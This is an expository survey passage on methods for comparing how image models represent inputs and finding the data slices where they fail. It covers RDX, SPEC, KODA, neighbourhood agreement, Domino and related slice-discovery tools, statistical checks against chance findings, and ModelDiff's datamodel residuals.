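RDX is partly a response to the weaknesses of concepts extracted from each model separately. Kondapaneni and colleagues illustrate one weakness with a concept for roundness, using pictures of shapes that range from squares to circles. The concept responds a little to rounded squares and most strongly to circles, so a viewer who sees only the strongest responses could conclude that the concept is "circle". If an extraction method splits roundness into narrower concepts, it may split it at different points in two models, so that the concepts overlap without matching.

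Single images are also difficult to explain. In the digit experiment, one ordinary 5 was represented as a weighted mixture of a concept for odd-looking 5s and 8s and another for normal 8s. To understand how two models represent that image, a reader would have to mentally combine the concepts in one such mixture for each model, and the concepts would differ slightly between the two.

This criticism only partly applies to RSVC's residual collages, but each collage covers a single concept, so a small difference spread over several concepts may not stand out in any collage.

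### Tests with known differences

The first test used the digit classifiers with 94% and 98% accuracy, whose strongest concept images had been practically indistinguishable. The RDX grids for the weaker version mixed 3s, 5s and 8s written in similar styles. The grids for the stronger version showed tidy groups of difficult 3s and 5s but no 8s, which suggested that the two versions differed less on 8s. Simple classifiers trained on the two representations supported this, giving the same answer for 98% of the 8s, compared with 95% of the 3s and 95% of the 5s. A sparse autoencoder misleadingly made the weaker version seem to separate the digits better.

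In another test, the researchers trained two networks on digits, some of which were upside down. The first network had to give a flipped 6 the same label as a normal 6, and the second had to give it a new label. The first should therefore mix flipped and normal digits, and the second should separate them. RDX found mixed groups of 6s, 7s and 9s in the first network, and separate groups of normal 3s, flipped 5s and flipped 2s in the second. K-means and NMF produced grids with no clear connection to the flipping.

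The third test used bird photographs and a model that scores each bird on 112 named attributes, such as a spotted wing. The researchers deleted the spotted-wing score and compared the remaining 111 with the full set. In the reduced version, RDX found groups that mixed birds with and without spots, and in the full version it found groups mostly of birds with spotted wings. Factorising each version separately gave nearly the same grids for both, showing types of bird unrelated to spots.

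This test is demanding in one respect because 111 of the 112 numbers are identical. But the researchers knew what to look for in all three tests, and nobody had to describe the grids without knowing that.

### DINO, CLIP and their successors

The remaining comparisons involve large models whose differences were unknown. Kondapaneni and colleagues compared DINO with DINOv2, a later model that also learned from unlabeled pictures, on small sets of easily confused ImageNet categories. One set contained gibbons, siamangs and spider monkeys. DINOv2's groups mostly followed the type of animal, with one for tan gibbons and another for gibbons with white fur on the chin. DINO's groups often followed the setting: primates behind fences, distant primates among branches, and blurry pictures taken through glass.

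A simple classifier trained on DINO's representation identified 91.8% of these primates, and one trained on DINOv2's identified 92.1%. The two representations differed far more in how they arranged the images than in classification accuracy.

The other pair was CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, and a version of CLIP trained further on species photographs from iNaturalist, a platform for recording wildlife. On four species of maple, a classifier trained on CLIP's representations reached 75.2% accuracy, and one trained on the fine-tuned version's reached 79.6%. Four of the fine-tuned model's five grids each contained a single species, while none of CLIP's did. One would expect this difference after training on species labels, so the result is useful for checking RDX but adds only a little to what was already known about the models.

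The grids were only partly related to classification mistakes. The fine-tuned model put red maples in autumn colours and silver maples into separate groups, each tighter than in CLIP, but classifiers trained on either model's representation did reasonably well on both. On a grid of young, bushy maples, the fine-tuned model's classifier got eight of nine images right, while CLIP's got four. With only nine images in a grid, these counts are just a guide to where to investigate further.

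On crows and ravens, fine-tuning did not help (79.0% before and 78.7% after), but RDX still found groups specific to each model. One of CLIP's groups consisted of footprints in mud, sand and snow.

None of the RDX comparisons pairs two training runs that differ only in the random seed. Given the 710 images that Kolling and colleagues found, some of the groups could be due to chance in training, especially where the two models have nearly equal accuracy.

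### Scoring the grids

To compare RDX with other methods, Kondapaneni and colleagues devised the binary success rate. For a grid of images meant to be specific to model A, this is the fraction of image pairs whose rank distance is smaller in A than in B. Random pairs would succeed about half the time. RDX scored higher than K-means, PCA, NMF and sparse autoencoders on both the known and the unknown differences.

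The comparison favours RDX because RDX, unlike the other methods, selects images by nearly the same quantity that the success rate measures. A high score means that the images in a grid are closer together in one model than in the other, but a person may still see nothing in common between them.

The researchers warn against optimising the score for this reason. They compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to label 5s as 3s, using two versions of RDX that normalise distances differently. Both versions scored well. The expected difference was neat groups of 3s for the ordinary classifier, which appeared in all three of its grids with rank distances but in only one with the other normalisation. The researchers therefore treat the success rate as a rough guide that needs support from the images. They did use it to choose $\gamma$, on one comparison from each group of experiments.

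### What RDX gives up

RDX stores a distance for every pair of images, so its memory use grows with the square of their number. The researchers used up to about 5,000 images, or 25 million pairs, and a comparison of that size took 33 seconds. The full ImageNet training set has 1.28 million images, so storing all the distances at four bytes each would take more than six terabytes.

RDX also loses graded concepts. Roundness varies continuously, but each grid can show only one set of similar images, so RDX would split roundness into separate grids for circles, rounded squares and so on. A regression can predict a graded quantity without splitting it up.

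RDX also depends on how strongly a model represents a feature, which has little effect on linear regression. Suppose model B has a perfect feature for hands, but at a tenth of its strength in model A. A regression from B to A multiplies the feature by ten and leaves no residual. But hands barely affect the distances in B, so RDX would report them as specific to A.

RDX does not solve the exclusive-or problem either. If A's only feature is $u$ and B has separate units for $a$ and $b$, the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) have the same representation in A and are as far apart as possible in B. RDX would report a difference even though B has everything needed to compute $u$. Its grids are evidence of how a model arranges its inputs, but a residual is stronger evidence that the model lacks some information.

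### Mapping the spaces first

Some differences in arrangement disappear if one representation is first stretched or rotated to resemble the other. RDX has an optional step that does this by fitting a map from one whole representation to the other, rather than to a single concept. It searches for a matrix $M$ that makes $AM$ as similar as possible to $B$ according to CKA, using 70% of the images to fit the matrix and the rest to choose the best version. RDX then compares $AM$ with $B$ as usual.

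In the maple comparison, one of the groups RDX found without mapping was maples in autumn colours, which CLIP placed close together and the fine-tuned model spread out. This group disappeared after the researchers mapped the fine-tuned model's representation to CLIP's. Both models could represent autumn foliage, but it had less weight in the fine-tuned model's representation.

Differences that remain after mapping are more likely, though not certain, to involve information that one model lacks, which is also what residuals are meant to detect. Rare patterns barely affect CKA, so the search may neglect one that a regression aimed at it would recover. Kondapaneni and colleagues add that two different matrices can score equally well on CKA and still lead to different grids, both valid.

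Whether to map first depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to search for similar images by distance needs the unmapped comparison, because the stretching affects the search results. Someone who plans to train a new output layer may prefer the mapped comparison, since that layer can apply its own stretching.

### Cheaper comparisons with similarity matrices

Jalali, Dibaei Nia and Farnia (2025), in *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings*, present SPEC, a method that subtracts one model's table of similarities between inputs from the other's. The main eigenvectors of the result give each input a weight, and the inputs with the largest weights form a group that is tight in one model and looser in the other. SPEC can compute these eigenvectors without storing every pair of inputs. It uses a much smaller table whose size depends on the number of features, so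 the computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

When the researchers wrote misleading words across ImageNet photographs, the images in each group specific to CLIP shared a word, while those in each group specific to DINOv2 shared visual content. DINOv2 grouped photographs of dogs by breed, and CLIP grouped them by pose. SPEC also works on text. On 10,000 generated sentences, CLIP grouped the sentences by the objects they mentioned, while RoBERTa, a language model, grouped them by profession and gender.

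Subtraction has a weakness, which Wu, Jalali and Farnia (2026), in *KODA*, set out to fix. Suppose that one group of images has a tightness of 0.9 in model A and 0.5 in model B, and another has 0.35 in A and 0 in B. Subtraction ranks the first group higher, 0.4 against 0.35, although both models recognise it as a group. KODA instead sets a ceiling $\epsilon$ on tightness in B and looks for the tightest group in A that stays below it:

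$$\max_x \; x^\top K_A x \quad \text{with } x^\top K_B x \le \epsilon \text{ and } \lVert x \rVert = 1$$

Here $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the tables of similarities, and $x$ contains one weight per input. With a ceiling of 0.1, KODA would select the second group.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the inputs KODA selects matter for a task. They measured how often CLIP and SigLIP, a similar model with a different training objective, ranked the right caption for a picture first. On the full dataset, CLIP did so 32.6% of the time and SigLIP 42.6%. On the selected inputs, the figures fell to 18% and 34%, so the gap grew from 10 percentage points to 16. This result links the selected inputs to performance more directly than any RDX result so far, though it comes from one pair of models and one dataset.

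### Neighbourhood agreement

Sometimes it is enough to know which inputs two models represent differently, without a description of the difference. Neighbourhood agreement gives each input such a score. For an input $x$, find its $k$ nearest neighbours in a fixed collection of images according to one model, and do the same for each of the other models. With $N_0(x)$ for the first model's neighbours and $N_1(x), \dots, N_{M-1}(x)$ for the others', the score is

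$$\mathrm{NA}_k(x) = \frac{1}{M-1} \sum_{m=1}^{M-1} \frac{|N_0(x) \cap N_m(x)|}{k}$$

If $k$ is 50 and the first model shares 20 neighbours with a second model and 10 with a third, the score is the average of 0.4 and 0.2, which is 0.3.

Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, explain why shared neighbours should matter. They prove that a spread in the activations need not affect any prediction, whereas a shared neighbour limits how much the predictions can differ. Suppose that some reference image lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$ in every model, and that $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, across models, of the predictions for that reference image. Then the variance of the predictions for $x$ is at most

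$$(\sqrt{2}\,L\,\epsilon + \sigma)^2$$

where $L$ limits how fast a prediction can change as the activations change. If the neighbour is close and the models agree about it, they can't disagree much about $x$.

Under stronger assumptions, a partial converse also holds. If an input has no shared neighbour, either it is far from the whole reference collection in every model or the models' predictions for it conflict. A low score can therefore mean that the image is unusual rather than that the models disagree about it.

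To test the idea, Park and colleagues trained sets of ten networks that differed only in their seeds. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 if two measures rank the inputs in the same order and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. A variant of neighbourhood agreement had correlations of 0.17 to 0.42 with how well the networks' representations of an input worked for a range of classification tasks. The plain variance of the activations had correlations of −0.20 to 0.14.

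### Predicting disagreement from one model

Measuring agreement requires running every model and searching a large collection for each new input. In September 2026, Ma, Han and colleagues reported in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* that a single model's representation is often enough to estimate the agreement. They used 1.28 million images to measure agreement between CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, with $k = 50$. They then trained a small neural network to predict the score from one model's activations alone.

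On 100,000 new images, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement was between 0.708 and 0.746, depending on which of the three models supplied the activations. Squaring these figures gives 0.50 to 0.56, so the predictions account for about half of the variation in measured agreement across images. Other combinations of models gave similar correlations, from 0.70 to 0.77.

Part of this success could arise because the input model's own neighbours are half of every comparison in the score. Ma and colleagues checked this by using CLIP's activations to predict the agreement among three other models. The correlation fell to 0.578, which is still substantial. Models in general seem to disagree about some images, and CLIP's activations contain information about which ones, though the experiment doesn't identify what that information is.

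The predictions are less reliable on unfamiliar images. Without retraining, the correlation ranged from 0.405 for satellite pictures to 0.661 for aircraft. It was 0.726 on ImageNet pictures with light noise and 0.394 on those with heavy noise. The neighbourhoods found by the three models became less similar under heavy noise, where a warning of disagreement would be useful, but the predictor tracked this change poorly.

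Lower agreement is also associated with more classification errors. In a sample of 10,000 images, Ma and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on each of the three representations were all correct on 68.3% of the images with an agreement of at least 0.4, but on only 24.1% of those with an agreement below 0.1.

Across nine other datasets, the relation was weaker. The average Kendall correlation with the errors of a classifier trained on CLIP's activations was 0.18 for measured disagreement and 0.21 for predicted disagreement. The researchers suggest that training the predictor filters out some of the noise in the measured scores. The predictor may also have learned to recognise images that are hard for any model to classify, which would raise its correlation with errors without making it a better measure of disagreement. With a correlation of 0.21, predicted disagreement can help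 choose a batch of images to check, but it is a poor basis for rejecting any single prediction.

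## Grouping errors into slices

A signal that is too weak to be reliable for a single image can still be useful for a group of images, because chance errors tend to average out. Slice discovery looks for slices, which are groups of inputs that share a describable property and on which a model does worse than on other inputs. The search needs no labels for that property, so it can find problems that nobody thought to check for.

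*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes how some models that detect collapsed lungs in X-rays rely on chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. These models often miss a collapsed lung when the X-ray shows no drain. Hospital records may not indicate which X-rays show a drain, so a researcher can't simply compare accuracy with and without one.

### Two kinds of residual

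Slice discovery starts from the label residual, which is the difference between the label and the model's prediction. If a photograph shows a barbell, so that the label is 1, and ViT-S gives "barbell" a probability of 0.2, the label residual is 0.8. The cross-model residual is instead the fitted map's error in predicting ResNet-50's concept coefficient.

Cross-model residuals are easier to collect than label residuals, because a researcher can compute them for any number of unlabelled photographs. But a large cross-model residual doesn't necessarily mean that the model was wrong, as a large label residual does unless the label itself is wrong. ResNet-50 may be responding to hands that aren't there. Even if the hands are there, ViT-S may still classify the photograph correctly.

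A large cross-model residual is therefore only a reason to look further. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats disagreement between language models' outputs the same way. In one software migration, a second model's different output exposed a faulty translation that had been missed, but two different outputs can also both be valid.

### How Domino finds slices

Domino has three steps: embedding the inputs, grouping them, and describing the groups in words.

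For photographs, the embedding usually comes from CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in the same space. For X-rays and brain recordings, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar models on doctors' reports. Domino needs only the predictions of the classifier being examined, not its activations.

The grouping step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of $k$ overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. Write $z_i$ for the embedding of input $i$, $y_i$ for its label, $h_i$ for the classifier's prediction and $S_j$ for membership of cluster $j$. Domino searches for the clusters that maximise

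$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\, P(z_i \mid S_j)\, P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\, P(h_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the content of the picture. At zero, Domino would group pictures by content alone. Eyuboglu and colleagues set it to 10. Suppose the classifier predicts "no barbell" for a picture, as it does for 90% of cluster 1 and 30% of cluster 2. With $\gamma = 1$, the prediction favours cluster 1 by a factor of 3. With $\gamma = 10$, the factor is $3^{10}$, or about 59,000.

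Such a heavy weight makes sense because an embedding can still contain 128 numbers after Domino compresses it. When the researchers simply appended the classifier's loss to the embedding, ordinary clustering often failed to find the slices, probably because the other numbers outweighed the loss. They advise lowering $\gamma$ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the classifier does well on them.

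Domino fits 25 clusters and keeps those where the mix of labels differs most from the mix of predictions. For each class, this difference is the absolute value of the cluster's average label residual. Opposite errors cancel in the average, so if half of a cluster were missed barbells and the other half false alarms, the difference would be zero even though every prediction was wrong. Domino makes this less likely by starting each cluster from a single type of outcome, such as missed barbells.

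Domino describes a slice by averaging its embeddings and subtracting the average embedding of its most common class. If that class is barbells, the subtraction removes what all barbell photographs have in common and leaves what is particular to the slice. Domino then picks the phrase whose embedding best fits the remainder. For ImageNet, the candidates are "a photo of" followed by each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia.

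### What shape is a slice?

Any such method has to assume something about how a slice looks in the representation. Domino's clusters are stretched clouds in CLIP's space. Spotlight, an earlier method by d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), looks for a single round region in the classifier's own final hidden layer. An input with representation $x_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i = \max\left(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\; 0\right)$$

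which is 1 at the centre $\mu$ and falls to 0 at the edge. Spotlight adjusts the centre and the width (through $\tau$) to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. It also requires a minimum total weight, 2% of the dataset for images, because otherwise the region could shrink to the single worst input. To find another region, it reduces the losses of the inputs it has already covered and searches again.

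On Amazon reviews, the first region contained Spanish reviews, which a model trained on English consistently classified as negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, so reading the worst errors one by one would have mostly turned up bad labels instead of this pattern.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) introduced PlaneSpot in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. It flattens the classifier's representation into a two-dimensional map, adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third coordinate, and fits bell-shaped clusters, so each slice is a compact group of points. But when the researchers looked at maps of several well-known datasets, many of the known slices were tiny clusters or had odd shapes that a standard clustering algorithm would probably miss.

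### Tests with planted slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's slices, so researchers test these methods by planting slices themselves. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases of three kinds. In the first, one type of input was rare in the training data. In the second, the label was correlated with another attribute. In the third, one type of input had many wrong labels. They scored each method by precision at 10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice.

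Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. It named the slice correctly on the first attempt in 35% to 41% of the natural-image cases, depending on the kind of slice. But sorting the images by true and predicted class worked better than Domino on slices caused by a correlation. For instance, if a classifier uses the sky to detect birds, its false positives will mostly be images of sky without birds, and sorting groups these together without any clustering.

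For trained natural-image classifiers, CLIP's embeddings gave a precision nearly 15 points higher than the classifier's own activations did. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, where a classifier that relies on an attribute probably represents it too.

Plumb and colleagues ran a similar test on images of simple shapes and then on photographs. They mislabelled certain groups of training images so that the classifier would fail on them, and counted how many of these groups each method found.

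| Method | Simple shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |

The drop is larger than it looks, because the researchers used a more lenient definition of success for the photographs. Domino overtook Spotlight on the photographs partly because it uses CLIP, which was trained on similar pictures. All the methods did worse when a classifier had several planted slices, and they often merged two or more into one. Real classifiers presumably have many slices, so tests with a single planted slice probably overstate how well the methods work.

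### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A slice is of little use if it misleads people about where the model fails. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices to 15 computer science students, who wrote 180 descriptions of groups on which they thought a model did badly. The researchers then collected photographs that matched each description, and counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the object in general.

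There were enough photographs to test 136 descriptions. Of the descriptions tested, 73% of those for Domino's slices were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot's slices and 35% for random collections of errors. Only the difference between Domino and the random errors was statistically significant.

How well a description fitted the slice made almost no difference to whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 displayed pictures matched the description, 60% of descriptions were correct, compared with 61% overall for the two methods. Plumb and colleagues had explained how this can happen. If a model is right about 90% of zebras with people, a method that returns only the other 10% shows a coherent set of pictures but makes the model's accuracy on such pictures look like zero.

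Three participants described each slice, and for 75% of the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, at least one description differed in meaning from the others.

RSVC's collages have the same problem, since they show only the patches with the most extreme residuals. If the under-predicted patches seem to show hands without plates, the next step is to collect other patches of hands without plates, whatever their residuals, and check whether the map under-predicts those too.

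### Naming slices with language models

Some recent methods reverse Domino's order and begin with the description. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asks Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, to list ways in which an object detector might fail, such as on a bicycle partly hidden by a person. Gemini also writes descriptions based on captions of the actual images. A second model, which accepts both images and text, scores how well each object fits each description. GH-ESD keeps a description if errors become more common as the score rises.

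To test this, the researchers built a benchmark from the real errors of several detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects. Three experts defined 42 slices, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to them. On the detection slices, GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, a method that searches combinations of tags.

GH-ESD also produced 102 slices, compared with HiBug2's 3,666, so there are far fewer to read. About 74% of GH-ESD's slices were relevant to an expert-defined slice, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro judged relevance, and it may have been biased towards descriptions in its own style.

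A more practical test used a slice to improve a detector. Extra training that emphasised partly hidden bicycles raised a standard accuracy score for bicycles from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary extra training on bicycles raised it only to 28.6.

However, names that come from an outside model can be wrong. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a slice of misclassified women for which Domino suggested the name "man". The CB-SLICE method works with concept bottleneck models, classifiers that first predict a list of named concepts and then compute the category from those predictions. It groups errors by the concepts behind them, so the names come from the classifier itself.

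In one case, such a classifier mistook some land birds over water for waterbirds. The background alone doesn't explain these errors, since the classifier got about 80% of land birds over water right. CB-SLICE traced the errors in this slice mainly to a wrong prediction of "medium size", a trait associated with waterbirds because they made up about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset. However, CB-SLICE requires a classifier built around labelled concepts, which ResNet-50 and ViT-S are not.

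Scores from different papers are hard to compare. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, Domino's precision at 10 was 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' tests but 0.53 in Konforti and colleagues' tests of an ordinary network. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues took their validation images from the training set, where birds on the "wrong" background are rare.

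For text, *ProbeLLM* (2026) groups a language model's failures by embeddings of the question, the model's answer and a checker's verdict. Another language model then describes the groups. An algorithm can also reduce human checking by choosing which examples a person should check. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) report in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* that this approach achieved competitive accuracy on several slices of toxic comments with 2% to 10% of the slice labels.

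### Clustering by cross-model residual

Slice discovery and cross-model residuals could work together. What follows is a proposal, since no published experiment seems to have tested it:

1. Fit the map from ViT-S to ResNet-50's concepts as in RSVC, and compute the residuals for new photographs. Labels apply to photographs but residuals apply to patches, so give each photograph a single value, such as the residual furthest from zero among its 16 patches.
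2. Cluster the photographs by content and residual together. In Domino's formula, the residual would replace the label and the prediction.
3. Label a random sample from each cluster, and compare ViT-S's accuracy inside the cluster with its accuracy elsewhere.

Here is an invented result for 1,000 gym photographs, where the task is to decide whether each one shows a barbell:

| Cluster | Photographs | Average residual | ViT-S correct | ResNet-50 correct |
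|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands on a bar, plates out of view | 100 | +0.5 | 60% | 88% |
| Loaded bar on a rack, no people | 100 | −0.5 | 92% | 91% |
| Very dark photographs | 100 | 0.0 | 58% | 57% |
| Everything else | 700 | 0.0 | 90% | 90% |

The photographs of hands form a failure slice. ViT-S classifies about 60% of them correctly, compared with about 87% of the other 900. The photographs of loaded bars have equally large residuals, because plates again act as a proxy for hands, but these are harmless because ViT-S still recognises the barbell. The residuals alone could not have shown which cluster was the problem.

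Even for the failure slice, the table doesn't prove that a missing feature for hands causes the errors. For example, these photographs may also be close-ups, and ViT-S may be bad at close-ups. Painting out the hands, as described earlier, would help separate these explanations.

The residuals miss the failure on dark photographs because both models have the same difficulty with them. Shared failures like this are a realistic concern, since *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space* (2022) reports that descriptions of images that are hard for a ResNet-18 also pick out hard images for other architectures. The proposal can therefore add to ordinary slice discovery but not replace it.

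The evidence on whether it would work is mixed. The correlation that Ma and colleagues found between disagreement and errors was weak and varied by subject. It was 0.32 for pictures of food but only 0.09 for cars and for satellite images. These figures are for single images, and averaging over a cluster might give a clearer signal.

*Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) examines networks trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to an image. Pairs of these networks often gave different predictions, but their representations were about as similar on images where they disagreed as on images where they agreed. The paper suggests that the final classifiers cause the disagreements. If so, residuals from the layer before the output would not reveal them.

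*FailureScope* (2026) is close to the proposal in another way. It clusters tasks by which language models fail them, using test results and some information about content but no activations. Of the clusters, 86.7% contained tasks from more than one benchmark. To check that the clusters weren't due to chance, the researchers shuffled each model's results among the tasks 1,000 times and found that the real clusters were much more distinct than the shuffled ones.

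### Chance findings and fresh data

Some groups have high error rates by chance. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of inputs and its errors are completely random. A group of 20 inputs still has about a 4% chance of containing five or more errors, so among 100 such groups, about four will have an observed error rate of at least 25%. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns of this problem, particularly for small slices. Methods such as Domino make it worse because they use the errors to form the groups.

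The usual remedy is to measure the error rate again on fresh data. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model, on 160 questions that required looking up codes in linked tables. They used half of the questions to search for properties associated with errors and the other half to check them. The error rate was higher on questions that needed a long chain of lookups, by 67 percentage points in the first half and 48 in the second. Six properties passed both stages. From the first half to the second, the difference in error rate shrank for the three properties where it had been largest and grew for the other three, as one would expect if luck had affected the original ranking.

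*Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) points out that harmless groups can still look bad by chance when checked on fresh data. If a harmless group has a 5% chance of looking bad in each half of the data, it has a 0.25% chance of looking bad in both. Among 1,000 such groups, about two or three would look bad in both. Splitting the data also makes real effects easier to miss. In the paper's example, the chance of detecting one falls from 99% to 76%.

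It is therefore better to test groups on fresh data and also correct for the number of groups. *SubROC* (2025) searches for groups in one part of the data, tests them on another and then applies such a correction. Repantis and colleagues used simulations with no real patterns to compare two ways of choosing candidates: the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, and their own method, JANUS, which shuffles each property among the examples to see how large a difference chance can produce. With 41 candidate properties, JANUS reported at least one false pattern in 8.5% of the simulations, even after the check on fresh data, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg.

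Strict testing often misses real differences when data are scarce. In simulations the size of its three audits (115 to 160 examples), JANUS confirmed a real 10-percentage-point difference less than 4% of the time. A small audit that finds no slices is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

Clustering by cross-model residual has the advantage of not using labels, so the first accuracy check already counts as fresh, and the researcher needs to correct only for the number of clusters. With 20 clusters, the simplest correction (Bonferroni) divides the usual 5% threshold by 20, giving 0.25%. The invented failure slice easily meets this threshold, because if ViT-S's true accuracy on those 100 photographs were 87%, the chance of getting 60 or fewer right would be below one in a million. But if the researcher looks at the accuracies and then redraws the clusters, the new clusters need new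 photographs.

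## Telling a spurious cue from a real one

In the barbell comparison, ResNet-50 seems to have a concept, hands lifting a barbell, that ViT-S lacks. This concept may be a shortcut rather than an advantage, because hands may be common in photographs of barbells, but a barbell can also appear without them. The extra concept in the pink-square experiment was a shortcut. The residuals can look the same whether a model has learned real knowledge or a shortcut, so telling the two apart takes other evidence.

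A feature is a spurious cue if it predicts the label in the training data but not for the reason the task intends. The standard example is the Waterbirds dataset, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds and the pasted-in background usually matches the bird. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, gives the number of training photographs of each kind:

| | Land background | Water background |
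|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 photographs, or 95%, and wrong on the other 240. Researchers call the four combinations of bird type and background groups, and they report accuracy on the group where it is lowest. In *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021), an ordinary network was 97.3% accurate on average but only 72.6% accurate on waterbirds with a land background.

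RSVC's importance score can't identify a shortcut either, because a shortcut can contribute a lot to the category score.

### How ModelDiff compares training data

*MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022; presented at ICML 2023) compares models by the training examples that their predictions depend on, instead of by their activations. It compares two learning algorithms, or recipes for training a model, and averages over many models trained with each, so differences due to a single random seed mostly cancel out.

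The method builds on datamodels. To get the datamodel for a test photograph $x$, a researcher trains thousands of models, each on a random half of the training set $S$, and records how confidently each one classifies $x$ correctly. A linear regression with a lasso penalty then predicts this confidence from which training examples were in the half:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x, S')] \approx \theta_x \cdot \mathbf{1}_{S'}$$

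Here $f(x, S')$ is the confidence after training on the subset $S'$, and $\mathbf{1}_{S'}$ is a list with a 1 for each training example in $S'$ and a 0 for every other. The datamodel $\theta_x$ has one weight per training example. A large positive weight means that models tend to be more confident about $x$ if they trained on that example.

Entry 17 of a datamodel refers to training example 17 for both algorithms, so the algorithms can be compared without fitting a map between their activations. This requires both algorithms to use the same training set.

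ModelDiff scales each datamodel to length 1. It then takes algorithm 1's datamodel for a photograph and subtracts its projection on algorithm 2's:

$$\theta^{(1 \setminus 2)} = \theta^{(1)} - \left(\theta^{(1)} \cdot \theta^{(2)}\right)\theta^{(2)}$$

The result is the residual datamodel. The projection is the multiple of algorithm 2's weights that best predicts algorithm 1's, so algorithm 1 serves as the reference model. A residual datamodel is a list of numbers for each test photograph, unlike the residuals in RSVC.

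Suppose there are only two training photographs, a duck on grass and a gull on a lake, and the test photograph shows a duck on a lake. Algorithm 1's datamodel is (0.6, 0.8) and algorithm 2's is (1, 0). Algorithm 2 depends only on the training photograph with the same kind of bird, while algorithm 1 also depends on the one with the same background. The product $\theta^{(1)} \cdot \theta^{(2)}$ is 0.6, so the projection of algorithm 1's datamodel onto algorithm 2's is (0.6, 0). The residual is (0, 0.8), which is algorithm 1's dependence on the lake. In the other direction, the residual is (1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48), because algorithm 2 depends more on the duck and less on the lake than algorithm 1 does.

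Nobody can directly read residuals that cover thousands of training examples, so ModelDiff uses principal component analysis to find the weighted combinations of training examples along which the residuals vary most. It then displays the test photographs whose residuals best match each combination. Shah and colleagues also check that each combination explains much of the variation in algorithm 1's datamodels but little in algorithm 2's.

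A person then guesses what the displayed photographs have in common and adds that feature to other images. If the guess is right, adding it changes the predictions of one algorithm's models much more than the other's.

### Three case studies

Shah and colleagues applied ModelDiff to three common training choices. They compared models trained with and without data augmentation (random crops and mirror images), with and without ImageNet pretraining, and with more and less random noise in the optimiser, which they controlled through its learning rate and batch size. Each figure below is the average change in a model's confidence in the label, in percentage points.

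| Added feature | Label | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider web | Spider | +11, with augmentation | +1, without |
| Yellow polka dots | Salamander | +14, with augmentation | +2, without |
| Yellow square | Landbird | +12, without pretraining | −4, with pretraining |
| Human face | Landbird | +4, with pretraining | −1, without |
| Black-and-white patch | Dog | +14, with less noise | +9, with more |
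| Two rectangles | Truck | +7, with less noise | +2, with more |

The exact sizes depend on how strong the researchers made each addition, and the paper isn't fully consistent about them. For the spider web, it gives 11, 13 and 15 points in different places. The directions are more reliable. For every feature, the gap between the two algorithms grew as the addition became stronger.

A more accurate model can have a shortcut that a less accurate one lacks. On the task with 17 kinds of animal, augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89% but also made models more dependent on spider webs. On Waterbirds, pretraining raised accuracy on the worst group from 5.7% to 63.9% and removed the dependence on yellow, but it introduced a dependence on faces.

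Not all six features are clearly spurious. A web is not part of a spider, but yellow spots are a real trait of some salamanders. A model should be able to use the spots as evidence without labeling every dotted picture a salamander. ModelDiff can show that two algorithms depend on a feature to different degrees, but a person has to decide whether that dependence is acceptable for the task.

### What followed ModelDiff

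The main obstacle was the amount of training required. Shah and colleagues trained 50,000 models per algorithm for two case studies and 120,000 for the third, although a tenth as many gave similar datamodels in a test on Waterbirds. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) replaced most of this training with a calculation based on the gradients of a few trained models, and matched the accuracy of datamodels while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. *MAGIC* (2025) is a more recent method for the same task of predicting a model's output from its training data.

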